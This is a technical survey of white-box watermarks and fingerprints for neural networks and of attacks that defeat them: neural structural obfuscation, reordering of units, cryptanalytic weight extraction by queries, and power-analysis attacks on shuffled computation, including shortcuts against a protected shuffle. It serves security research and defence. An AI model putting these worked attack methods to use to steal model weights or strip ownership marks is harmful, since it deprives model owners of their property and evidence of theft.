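*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical watermarking scheme that Uchida and colleagues introduced in 2017. The owner condenses the weights of one layer into a list w and chooses a secret matrix X with one row for each bit of the message. The verifier computes Xw and reads each positive entry as a 1 and each negative entry as a 0. To embed the message, the owner adds a penalty for wrong bits to the training loss.

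For example, suppose a ReLU network has one input and three hidden units, with incoming weights w = (2, −1, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 2, 3). A thief moves the first unit to the end, so the incoming weights become (−1, 1, 2) and the outgoing weights (2, 3, 1). On the input 1, both versions output 5, but the verifier reads different messages:

| Row of X | Original weights | Reordered weights |
|---|---|---|
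| (1, −1, 0) | 3, read as 1 | −2, read as 0 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | −1, read as 0 | 3, read as 1 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 1, read as 1 | 5, read as 1 |

Reordering the weights w by a permutation P has the same effect as shuffling the columns of the key X, because X(Pw) = (XP)w. With a long message and a random key, the verifier then gets about half the bits right, as it would by guessing. The mark is still there, and anyone who knew P could read it with the key XPᵀ.

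### Attacks by reordering and by adding units

Li and colleagues tested the attack of reordering a layer's units on four watermarking schemes, including Uchida's, in their 2021 work on neuron alignment. They watermarked layers of 64 and 128 units in two ResNet image classifiers. Reordering the units reduced the rate of successful verification to 0.0% for every scheme.

Yan and colleagues' attack, neural structural obfuscation, goes further and changes the number of units. It adds dummy units, which leave the network's output unchanged for every input. The attack can build them in three ways, shown here with the network above:

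- **Zero:** add a unit with incoming weight 5 and outgoing weight 0.
- **Clique:** add two units that both have incoming weight 4, with outgoing weights 5 and −5, so that their contributions cancel.
- **Split:** replace the unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 3 by two units with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weights 1 and 2.

Together, these changes turn three units into seven, so a key with three columns no longer fits. A verifier could easily spot units with zero weights, so the full attack relies on cliques and splits. It also rescales the dummy units to resemble the original units and shuffles them together.

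Yan and colleagues tried the attack on nine published schemes, which store the mark in weights, activations or special layers called passports. After the attack, verification was no better than guessing for all nine, while the models worked as well as before. The attacker needs no training data, further training or knowledge of the watermark. By contrast, pruning a model enough to remove such marks usually ruins it.

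### Restoring the original units

An owner who has kept the original model can match the suspect model's units to it, and this still works after a good deal of fine-tuning and pruning. Li and colleagues instead have the owner prepare 160 secret inputs, called triggers. Each unit in the marked layer is assigned a code of 160 binary digits, one per trigger. The owner adjusts each trigger until every unit outputs a value close to either 0 or 2.5, depending on its digit for that trigger. To restore the order, the verifier feeds the triggers to the suspect model, reads each unit's code from its outputs and looks up the unit's original position.

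This put about 98% of the units in a 128-unit layer back in place, compared with about 1% when the triggers were ordinary images. Around 2% of the units always output zero, so no trigger could identify them. In ResNet-18, realignment raised the verification rate from zero to between 95% and 99%. If the thief had also fine-tuned the model, the rate was between 69% and 83%, and preparing the triggers on several altered versions of the model raised it to between 75% and 90%.

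Li and colleagues calculate that the codes would still be unambiguous with 40% of the digits wrong. But they check only whether there are enough possible codes. Two random codes of 160 digits differ in about 80 places, so 40 errors (25%) in the wrong places are enough to mistake one unit for another.

The verifier in this scheme needs the watermark key, the triggers, the codes and access to the suspect model's internal values. The scheme also assumes that the suspect model has the same number of units as the original. Yan and colleagues tried their own clean-up procedure against dummy units, but it recovered the mark only when the verifier also had the original watermarked model.

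Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, aimed to remove this requirement. Their method, CANON, runs the suspect model on a small set of synthetic or public inputs to find channels that are always zero or always proportional to one another. It then merges the redundant channels and corrects every layer that takes them as input.

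Suppose a thief has split a unit with output h into two units with outputs h and 2h, whose outgoing weights are both 1. CANON writes the two outputs as Mh, where M is the column (1, 2), and replaces the next layer's weights W by WM:

(1, 1) · (1, 2) = 1 + 2 = 3

This restores a single unit with outgoing weight 3. For the clique above, the same calculation gives 5 − 5 = 0, so the merged unit has no effect and CANON can delete it. Where a skip connection adds the outputs of two branches, CANON applies the same change to both.

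Jiang and colleagues report that CANON made the watermark readable again in every case they tested, with no loss of accuracy, even when the attacker combined several kinds of dummy unit. The tests used convolutional networks, and the result does not extend to Transformers because CANON does not carry its corrections through attention or LayerNorm. The choice of test inputs also matters, because two units can respond identically to one image and still have unrelated weights.

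CANON's verifier needs the watermark key, the suspect's weights and the ability to run the model. The original model is used only for an optional check, which accepts any channel order and any positive rescaling, so it cannot confirm that the channels are in the positions the key refers to. Removing the dummy units does not reveal the original order of the remaining units either, because every order gives the same function. If the thief has shuffled those units too, a verifier whose key refers to positions still needs the owner's copy, a set of triggers, or a mark that the owner embedded in a canonical order.

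### Using the order as the mark

An owner can use the order itself as the mark, instead of protecting a mark from reordering. In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) consider a company that gives the same model to many customers and wants to know which of them leaked it. The company reorders each customer's copy differently, which gives each copy its own identity number without changing how well it works.

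For each layer, the company draws 256 random permutations in advance and encodes one byte by choosing one of them. To read the byte from a leaked copy, the company applies each of the 256 permutations to the original weights and picks the one that gives the closest match to the copy. The verifier therefore needs the original model and the list of permutations.

Fernandez and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers. Permuting both the attention heads and the MLP units stores 64 bytes. Rotating the queries and keys stores another 32 bytes, and rescaling the normalisation weights stores another 64. Marking a copy by permutation takes 3.5 seconds and needs no training, whereas most earlier watermarks required training or fine-tuning.

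Every byte of the marks remained readable after fine-tuning the model or pruning half its weights. After quantisation to three bits, the full method recovered all the permutation bytes, and a faster method that reads only 100 rows of each matrix recovered 72%. Recovering 50% of them would be more than enough to identify the customer.

A customer who knows the method can erase the mark by reordering the units again at random, a weakness that Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. The company can still match the units to its original and recover the combined permutation, but if the customer's permutation is uniformly random, the combined one is too, whatever byte the company had encoded. The company would then know that the model is an unauthorised copy, but not who leaked it. Using several kinds of transformation helps only against a customer who overlooks one of them.

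In *Hufu*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2024) use a permutation P as a secret key for reading a watermark. They fine-tune a Transformer so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but its output decodes to a secret vector when the verifier uses P to reorder the coordinates of every token's vector. The watermark appeared for every test input with the right permutation and for at most 3% of inputs with a wrong one. They argue that there are too many possible permutations for anyone to guess P.

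A thief who doesn't know P can disable this check by reordering the residual stream of the whole model with another permutation Q. By equivariance, this changes the key from P to Q⁻¹PQ. The verifier then has to work out Q, for instance by matching the stolen model to the owner's copy.

### Fingerprints that cancel the permutation

HuRef, a fingerprint that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the need to restore any order. One version compares the weights of two models position by position, and reordering defeats it. Another version uses products in which the permutation cancels. Let the rows of X be the embeddings of some chosen tokens, and compute

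XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ

Reordering the residual stream with P replaces X by XP, W_Q by PᵀW_Q and W_K by PᵀW_K. The product becomes

(XP)(PᵀW_Q)(PᵀW_K)ᵀ(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀW_QW_KᵀPPᵀXᵀ = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ

An invertible matrix M between queries and keys also cancels, as it does in the attention scores. HuRef treats the value and output matrices and the two MLP matrices similarly.

A dishonest accuser could choose tokens that make unrelated models look alike. *SELF* describes a search that started from random tokens and repeatedly kept those that made two unrelated models, Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, look most similar. After 100 rounds, their similarity had risen from 28% to 95%, with no change to either model. Choosing the tokens by a fixed public rule would limit this manipulation.

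SELF leaves out the embeddings X, so it doesn't require choosing tokens. Reordering the residual stream then turns W_QW_Kᵀ into PᵀW_QW_KᵀP, which reorders the rows and columns but keeps the singular values. SELF also uses the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K, the factors by which this matrix scales vectors whose direction it does not change. P cancels in this product, and multiplying W_Q by M and W_K by M⁻ᵀ turns it into MᵀW_QᵀW_KM⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues.

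For example, a head with a single query coordinate, reading from a residual stream with two coordinates, could have the column (1, 3) as W_Q and the column (2, 1) as W_K. The only nonzero singular value of W_QW_Kᵀ is the product of the columns' lengths, √10 × √5 ≈ 7.07. W_QᵀW_K is the single number 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. Swapping the two residual stream coordinates changes the columns to (3, 1) and (1, 2) but leaves both numbers the same.

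The full fingerprint is the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers. SELF scales each list to unit length, adds up the differences between two models' lists to get a distance, and counts a distance below 24 as evidence of common origin. Reordering the residual stream of OPT-1.3B gave a distance of 0.0049, due only to rounding. Applying random invertible matrices to the queries and keys gave at most 0.0259.

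Further training changes the fingerprint much more than reordering does. CodeLlama-7B, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, was at a distance of 12.7 from its parent. A heavily pruned descendant was at 23.3, just below the threshold of 24, and the closest unrelated model in the main comparison was at 34.5. On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families, SELF classified 99.6% of cases correctly, compared with 98.3% for HuRef. SELF's score is slightly inflated because it uses the threshold that worked best on LeafBench, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave over 99%.

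### Similar behaviour and shared origin

Other fingerprints compare how two models respond to the same texts, and many use centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of a matrix H be a model's internal vector for one text. The matrix HHᵀ then records how similar the model's vectors are for each pair of texts, and CKA measures how similar this matrix is between the two models. Reordering a model's units by a permutation matrix P doesn't change HHᵀ, because (HP)(HP)ᵀ = HHᵀ. The two models can also have different widths, because the size of HHᵀ depends only on the number of texts.

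*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, published in October 2026, objects that models can respond similarly without sharing an origin. Part of the problem is statistical, since two sets of random vectors score 0.976 on CKA with 200 texts and 8,192 coordinates, though a standard correction lowers this to 0.001. Even with the correction, pairs drawn from seven language models that do not derive from one another scored between 0.61 and 0.80. REEF, a CKA fingerprint, treats models that score below 0.5 as unrelated, so it would link every pair.

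Resetting the seven models to random weights lowered their average score from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore accounts for much of the similarity, probably because models learn similar things from similar text. Qwen3-1.7B even scored higher with the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own fine-tuned version (0.674).

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) finds groups of units that tend to be active together and compares how the groups' activity rises and falls over a text in two models. Reordering the units does not change which ones act together, and reordered copies scored at least 0.997. The method also identified Solar-10.7B as a derivative of Mistral-7B, with a score of 0.57, although its developers had added layers. Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B, which are unrelated, scored only 0.26 with FNF but 0.86 with CKA.

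However, FNF does not fully answer the objection. ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which share an architecture but differ in part of their training data, scored 0.58, about the same as Solar and Mistral and close to the 0.60 for two models descended from Llama 2. A score in this range is not enough to tell a copied model from one that the same developer trained separately by a similar recipe.

The October 2026 paper proposes TrFP, which follows a text's last token through the model. At each layer, it measures how much the layer changes the token's vector relative to the vector's length, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the vector has moved from its starting point. All three measurements depend only on lengths, which reordering preserves. The table compares six fingerprints on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, though direct weight comparison was tested on somewhat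 fewer pairs. A similarity of at least 0.5 counted as a match for every method. The last column gives the similarity between Qwen2.5-7B and a copy with its MLP units, attention and residual stream all reordered.

| Fingerprint | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared | Similarity after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef, direct weight comparison | 91.7% | 100% | 0.09 |
| HuRef, invariant products | 93.9% | 100% | 1.00 |
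| REEF | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| CREF | 100% | 2.1% | 1.00 |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 28.6% | 1.00 |
| TrFP | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The common threshold of 0.5 makes some of these methods look worse than they are. AttnDiff's scores, for example, averaged 0.988 for related pairs and 0.751 for unrelated pairs, so a higher threshold would separate them better. For REEF, no threshold would separate the pairs perfectly, because the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap.

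TrFP's verifier needs the owner's stored fingerprint, the suspect model's internal vectors, and a set of the owner's test texts. These texts must stay secret, because attackers can train a copy to look different on texts they have. When they did this with their own texts, the copy's similarity fell almost to −1 on those texts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's. Secrecy also lets a dishonest owner choose texts that make an innocent model look copied, as in the attack on HuRef. An owner could rule this out by depositing the texts with a third party before the suspect model appears.

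### Copies made by scaling and rotation

A watermark or fingerprint must identify every equivalent copy of a model, or a thief can publish a copy on which it fails. Equivalent copies include those made by scaling and rotation as well as reordering. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) considers thieves who combine permutations, scaling and invertible matrices.

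SELF's theorems cover permutations and the invertible matrices inside attention heads, but not the rescaling that Fernandez and colleagues apply to normalisation steps. A thief can multiply the normalisation weights γ by any nonzero factors and divide the matching rows of the next matrices by the same factors. In the two-coordinate example, doubling the first entry of γ and halving the first rows of W_Q and W_K gives the columns (0.5, 3) and (1, 1). The model computes the same function, but the singular value falls from 7.07 to 4.30 and the eigenvalue from 5 to 3.5. SELF rescales each list of values, but this removes only changes that affect every value in the list equally. The thief's rescaling also changes HuRef's products.

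A verifier can prevent this by merging γ into the next matrix before computing the fingerprint, because Diag(γ)W_Q is the same for all these copies. After this merge, both fingerprints also survive a rotation of the residual stream in models with RMSNorm. TrFP doesn't need this correction, because rescaling γ leaves the residual stream unchanged and rotation preserves lengths.

Dummy units produce equivalent copies too. In the network with incoming weights (2, −1, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 2, 3), the product of the two weight matrices is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3. After the zero, clique and split changes, it is 2 − 2 + 0 + 20 − 20 + 1 + 2, which is still 3. A fingerprint built from this product therefore survives Yan and colleagues' dummy units without clean-up. But a thief could add a dead unit, whose weights can change the product without affecting the output.

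The possible transformations also depend on the architecture. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that normalising the queries and keys, as some models do, affects which matrices someone can insert between them, as rotary position encoding also does. A verifier therefore has to work out the equivalent copies separately for each architecture.

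## Weight extraction by queries and physical measurement

A company that offers a model only through an online service keeps the weight file private, but an attacker can work out the weights of a small ReLU network from its outputs. The uniqueness theorems described earlier suggest that this is possible in principle, up to reordering and rescaling. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) demonstrated it in practice in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They compare the task to breaking a cipher by choosing the messages it encrypts, with the weights as the secret key. Their attacker knows the architecture, can send any list of numbers as input, and receives the raw output at 64-bit precision.

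### Reading a unit's weights from its fold

The attacker measures the slope of the network's output along a random line through input space and uses binary search to find the points where the slope changes. These points are folds in the output, where units switch on or off.

Suppose the search finds such a point at (2, 0), and the unit that causes it contributes 5·ReLU(2x₁ + 6x₂ − 4) to the output. At that point, the slope along x₁ changes by 5 × 2 = 10, and the slope along x₂ changes by 5 × 6 = 30. Every other unit stays on or stays off nearby, so it doesn't affect these changes. The attacker sees only 10 and 30 and concludes that the incoming weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. The input to the ReLU must be zero at (2, 0), so with weights of 1 and 3 the bias is −2.

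The common factor remains unknown, but the rescaling symmetry makes it irrelevant. The sign does matter, and it can't be determined from the fold's location, because a unit that is on where x₁ + 3x₂ < 2 would have its fold in the same place. To find the sign, the attacker looks for inputs that move this unit slightly in each direction while the rest of the layer stays the same. The output is constant on the side where the unit is off. Such inputs are not always available in deeper or wider networks. When they were not, Carlini and colleagues had to try combinations of signs, which takes exponential time.

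Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat them as the inputs to the second. The search finds folds from all the deeper layers at once, but only those from the layer under attack give the same weights when measured at different points. Around half of the previous layer's units are off at any one point, so each measurement gives only some of the weights. The attacker merges measurements that overlap. For example, (1, 3, ?) and (?, 6, 4) differ by a factor of 2 where they overlap, so together they give (1, 3, 2).

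### Why an unknown order does not protect the owner

The attacker cannot learn how the owner numbered the units, so they choose their own order, for instance by ranking the units by how many measurements belong to each. As in the attack on shuffled activations, each recovered layer fits the next, so the result is a matched reordering of the owner's network, with some units rescaled.

Attackers count an extraction as successful even if it recovers the units in a different order. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) mentions permutation as one reason why different sets of weights can be equivalent, and defines the attacker's goal as finding any of them. The owner could reshuffle the units after every query without disturbing the attack, because the outputs would stay the same. The different order in the extracted copy would also disable a watermark stored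 at fixed positions.

### How large a network attackers can extract

In 2024, researchers reported extracting a network with 1.2 million weights in eight hidden layers. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment recovered only the signs and took the absolute values as given. Existing methods for finding those values failed beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues got further by combining measurements from more points and filtering out folds that belonged to deeper layers.

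Two papers from September 2026 remove other assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not require knowing the number of layers or their widths. The attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on. If the guess is three too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in three zeros. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the predicted label, such as "cat" or "dog", instead of the raw output.

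| Attack | Hidden layers | Queries | Time | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 of 128 units | 3 million | Under an hour | Output error of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 8 units | 930 million | 19.5 hours | Relative error of at most 0.04% on 74% of the input space |
| Shen and colleagues | 2 of 64 units | 8 million | 44 minutes | Output error of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
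| Ito and colleagues | 4 or 6 of 16 units | – | – | Same label on over 98% of random inputs |

These attacks have recovered about 100,000 weights from a shallow network, and eight hidden layers from a very narrow one. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width to 16 units, small numerical errors built up and the attack stopped at the seventh layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies. Other work, such as *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), is extending extraction to convolutional networks.

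Transformers mostly use smooth activation functions, which have no folds. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, measure curvature instead. Each hidden unit bends the output along the direction of its incoming weights, and measurements of different outputs mix the same set of directions in different proportions. From 8,193 queries to an MLP in a small image Transformer, they recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity above 0.91, up to sign and order. They then held these directions fixed and fitted the MLP's other weights. When they replaced the original MLP with this substitute, the classifier gave the same answer as before more than 92% of the time.

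Shi and Fu (2026) similarly extracted weights from gated MLPs in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. With high-precision arithmetic, the typical error was below 1% for layers from Qwen, Llama and Gemma, although some tests covered only part of a layer's inputs or outputs. At the lower precisions they tested, the typical error was between 0.3% and 5%, and no test reproduced every stored weight.

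Both attacks require the attacker to choose a single MLP's inputs and see its outputs, which a user of an ordinary online service cannot do. Shi and Fu describe inferring the MLP's inputs and outputs from the model's final answers as an unsolved problem. A system that divides a model between several computers might expose these inputs and outputs, as some private-inference protocols do.

### Training units to resemble one another

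Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed what they describe as the first defence against these attacks. The attacker has to tell the units in a layer apart, so the owner trains them to be similar by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ · Σ (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁)²

Here pᵢ stands for the weights of unit i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The formula compares only neighbouring units, whereas the accompanying text describes comparing all pairs. Only the version with all pairs is independent of the units' order.)

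Suppose two units have incoming weights (1, 3) and (1, 2.8), and both have an outgoing weight of 1. Their folds lie close together, so a measurement may cross both at once. The slopes then change by 2 and 5.8, a ratio of 2.9, while the units' own ratios are 3 and 2.8. The attacker has to find places where the folds are far enough apart to measure separately.

Unlike a matched reordering, the penalty changes the function the network learns, which may raise or lower its accuracy. The owner also has to retrain a finished model, although the retrained model runs at the same speed.

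Kurian and Aysu tested networks that earlier researchers had extracted. They applied the penalty mainly to the first layer, because the attack has to start there. The table shows some of the networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Hidden layers | Time to extract without the defence | Accuracy without the defence | Change with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 units | 14 minutes | 70.34% | −0.32% |
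| 2 of 32 units | 48 minutes | 86.37% | +0.83% |
| 2 of 64 units | 1.8 hours | 91.41% | −0.37% |
| 8 of 16 units | 3.1 hours | 88.67% | −0.92% |

The attack failed to extract any of the protected networks within 48 hours. The widest networks, with 128 units per layer, were trained on random data, so the loss of accuracy from the protection at that width is unknown.

The explanation of why the defence works is less convincing. Kurian and Aysu illustrate it with two identical units, which the attack cannot separate but doesn't need to. If both units have the incoming weights (1, 3) and an outgoing weight of 1, the slopes change by 2 and 6. These changes have the same ratio as the incoming weights, and a single unit with an outgoing weight of 2 can replace the pair. The attack failed in such cases because it kept searching until it had found as many units as the architecture specified. An attacker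 who accepted fewer would still get an equivalent network, so any real protection must come from units that are similar but not identical.

Kurian and Aysu also estimate how often a random input turns one of two units on and the other off, which is when the attacker can tell them apart. For the least similar pair in one network, the defence reduced this probability from 0.74 to 0.0017. A million random inputs would still include about 1,700 that separate this pair, though fewer would separate more similar pairs. They acknowledge that the attack still takes polynomial time and that the defence only makes the search harder in practice.

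*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (November 2026) presented an attack on the defence in which the attacker groups measurements by unit differently. It argues that because extraction has several stages, mixing up some measurements need not prevent the attacker from recovering the weights.

### Measuring power instead of outputs

Someone who has the device running a model can measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, which depend slightly on the numbers the device processes. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes one attack that combines such measurements with queries, using emissions to tell whether individual ReLU units are on or off. A more direct method, correlation power analysis, recovers the weights one at a time.

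An attacker can estimate a weight from a processor's power use, which tends to vary with the number of 1s in the binary form of a result. On the inputs 3, 5 and 7, a weight of 5 gives the products 15, 25 and 35, which contain 4, 3 and 3 ones. A weight of 3 gives 9, 15 and 21, which contain 2, 4 and 3 ones. If the device uses the most power on the first input, 5 is the better guess. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker repeats this for many inputs and chooses the weight whose predictions correlate best with the measured power.

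The attacker also has to know which multiplication they are measuring, which they can tell from its timing. If a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ from left to right, the first burst of activity comes from w₁x₁. The device can prevent this by doing the multiplications in a new random order each time. A sum is permutation-invariant, so the result stays the same apart from rounding, and no weight has to move.

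This adds a third kind of reordering to those in storage and in revealed values:

| | Order in storage | Order in execution | Order of revealed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes place | Weights in a file | Multiplications in time | Activations that one party sees |
| How long an order lasts | Until someone rewrites the file | One run | Often one query |
| What keeps the result correct | Matching changes in adjoining weights, or a secret inverse | Nothing extra, because the device adds up the products | A party that restores the order |
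| How an attacker gets round it | Uses the reordered copy, or a reference model | Detects the order, or averages many runs | Sorts or matches the values |

Protection in one column does not carry over to another. If a device runs a model whose units are stored in a different order, power analysis recovers the weights in that order, and they work without being restored to the original order. Conversely, shuffling the order of the multiplications does not protect the weights from someone who can copy the file.

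### The Fisher–Yates shuffle and how it leaks

Software usually draws the random order with the Fisher–Yates shuffle, which works backwards through a list of N items numbered from 0:

```
for i = N-1, N-2, ..., 1:
    r = a random whole number
    j = r mod (i+1)
    swap items i and j
```

Here r mod (i+1) is the remainder when r is divided by i+1. For example, with the list A, B, C, D and the random numbers 22, 9 and 7, the first remainder is 22 mod 4 = 2, so D and C swap to give A, B, D, C. Next, 9 mod 3 = 0 swaps D with A to give D, B, A, C. Finally, 7 mod 2 = 1 leaves B in place. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible sequences of remainders, and each gives a different one of the 24 orders.

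*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that shuffling both units and multiplications would force an attacker to take about 47 million measurements, even for a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 units. But it describes how Ganesan and colleagues got round the shuffle. The shuffle uses remainders to choose its swaps. Calculating a remainder requires a division, and the device's power use reveals the numbers involved. An attacker who reads the remainders, for example 2, 0 and 1, can repeat the swaps, work out the order and put the measurements back in sequence. Ganesan and colleagues proposed a special shuffling circuit, which existing general-purpose chips do not have.

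### A protected shuffle

Puškáč and colleagues instead changed the software. Let n = i + 1 be the number of items still to shuffle. For each n, the device stores a secret number s that has no common factor with n, and its inverse s′, for which ss′ mod n = 1. It draws two random numbers, r and r′, and computes

t = (rs + r′n) mod n, then j = ts′ mod n

This gives the same j as r mod n. For example, let n = 7, s = 3, s′ = 5, r = 12 and r′ = 4. The device divides 12 × 3 + 4 × 7 = 64 by 7 and gets the remainder t = 1. It then computes j = 1 × 5 = 5, which is also 12 mod 7. The second step needs no division because it uses Blakely's method, which multiplies by repeated doubling and adding, subtracting n whenever the total gets too large. The attacker may learn 64 and 1 from the division but does not know s′. The term r′n prevents them from finding s as a common factor of many values of rs.

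The test used an ARM Cortex-M4 processor running a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 units. Without shuffling, a few hundred measurements were enough to recover a weight of 1.43. With the protected shuffle, 50,000 measurements gave only its sign. The protected shuffle takes roughly three times as long as an ordinary one, but shuffling is a small part of the computation. Compared with ordinary shuffling, it slowed the whole computation by 4% for layers of 100 units and 0.49% for layers of 1,000. Compared with no shuffling, the slowdown was 4% to 10%. The secret numbers take up about twice as much memory as a list of the largest layer's units.

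For layers of up to 20 units, Puškáč and colleagues count about 2⁴⁵ possible sets of the secret numbers s′. At one second per guess, trying them all would take about a million years.

The algorithm allows the attacker to test the numbers separately, whereas this estimate assumes that they must guess them all at once. The shuffle always starts from the same list, and its first swap decides which input comes last. For 20 inputs, the first s′ has only eight possible values. The attacker can try each one, use it to predict which input comes last in each run, and check the prediction against the power measurements. They can then move on to the next number, with only 126 values to test in total.

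The attacker can also recover one weight without guessing. When t is zero, j is also zero, whatever the value of s′, so the first input always comes last. The attacker can keep only those runs and analyse the final multiplication as if there were no shuffle. With seven inputs, about 7,000 of 50,000 runs would have t equal to zero.

Both shortcuts require the attacker to read t from the division, which Puškáč and colleagues assume is possible in their security argument. Their experiment did not test the shortcuts because it used only ordinary correlation analysis. Choosing new secret numbers for every run would prevent the attacker from testing guesses across runs, but it would not hide the zeros, because zero times any number is zero.
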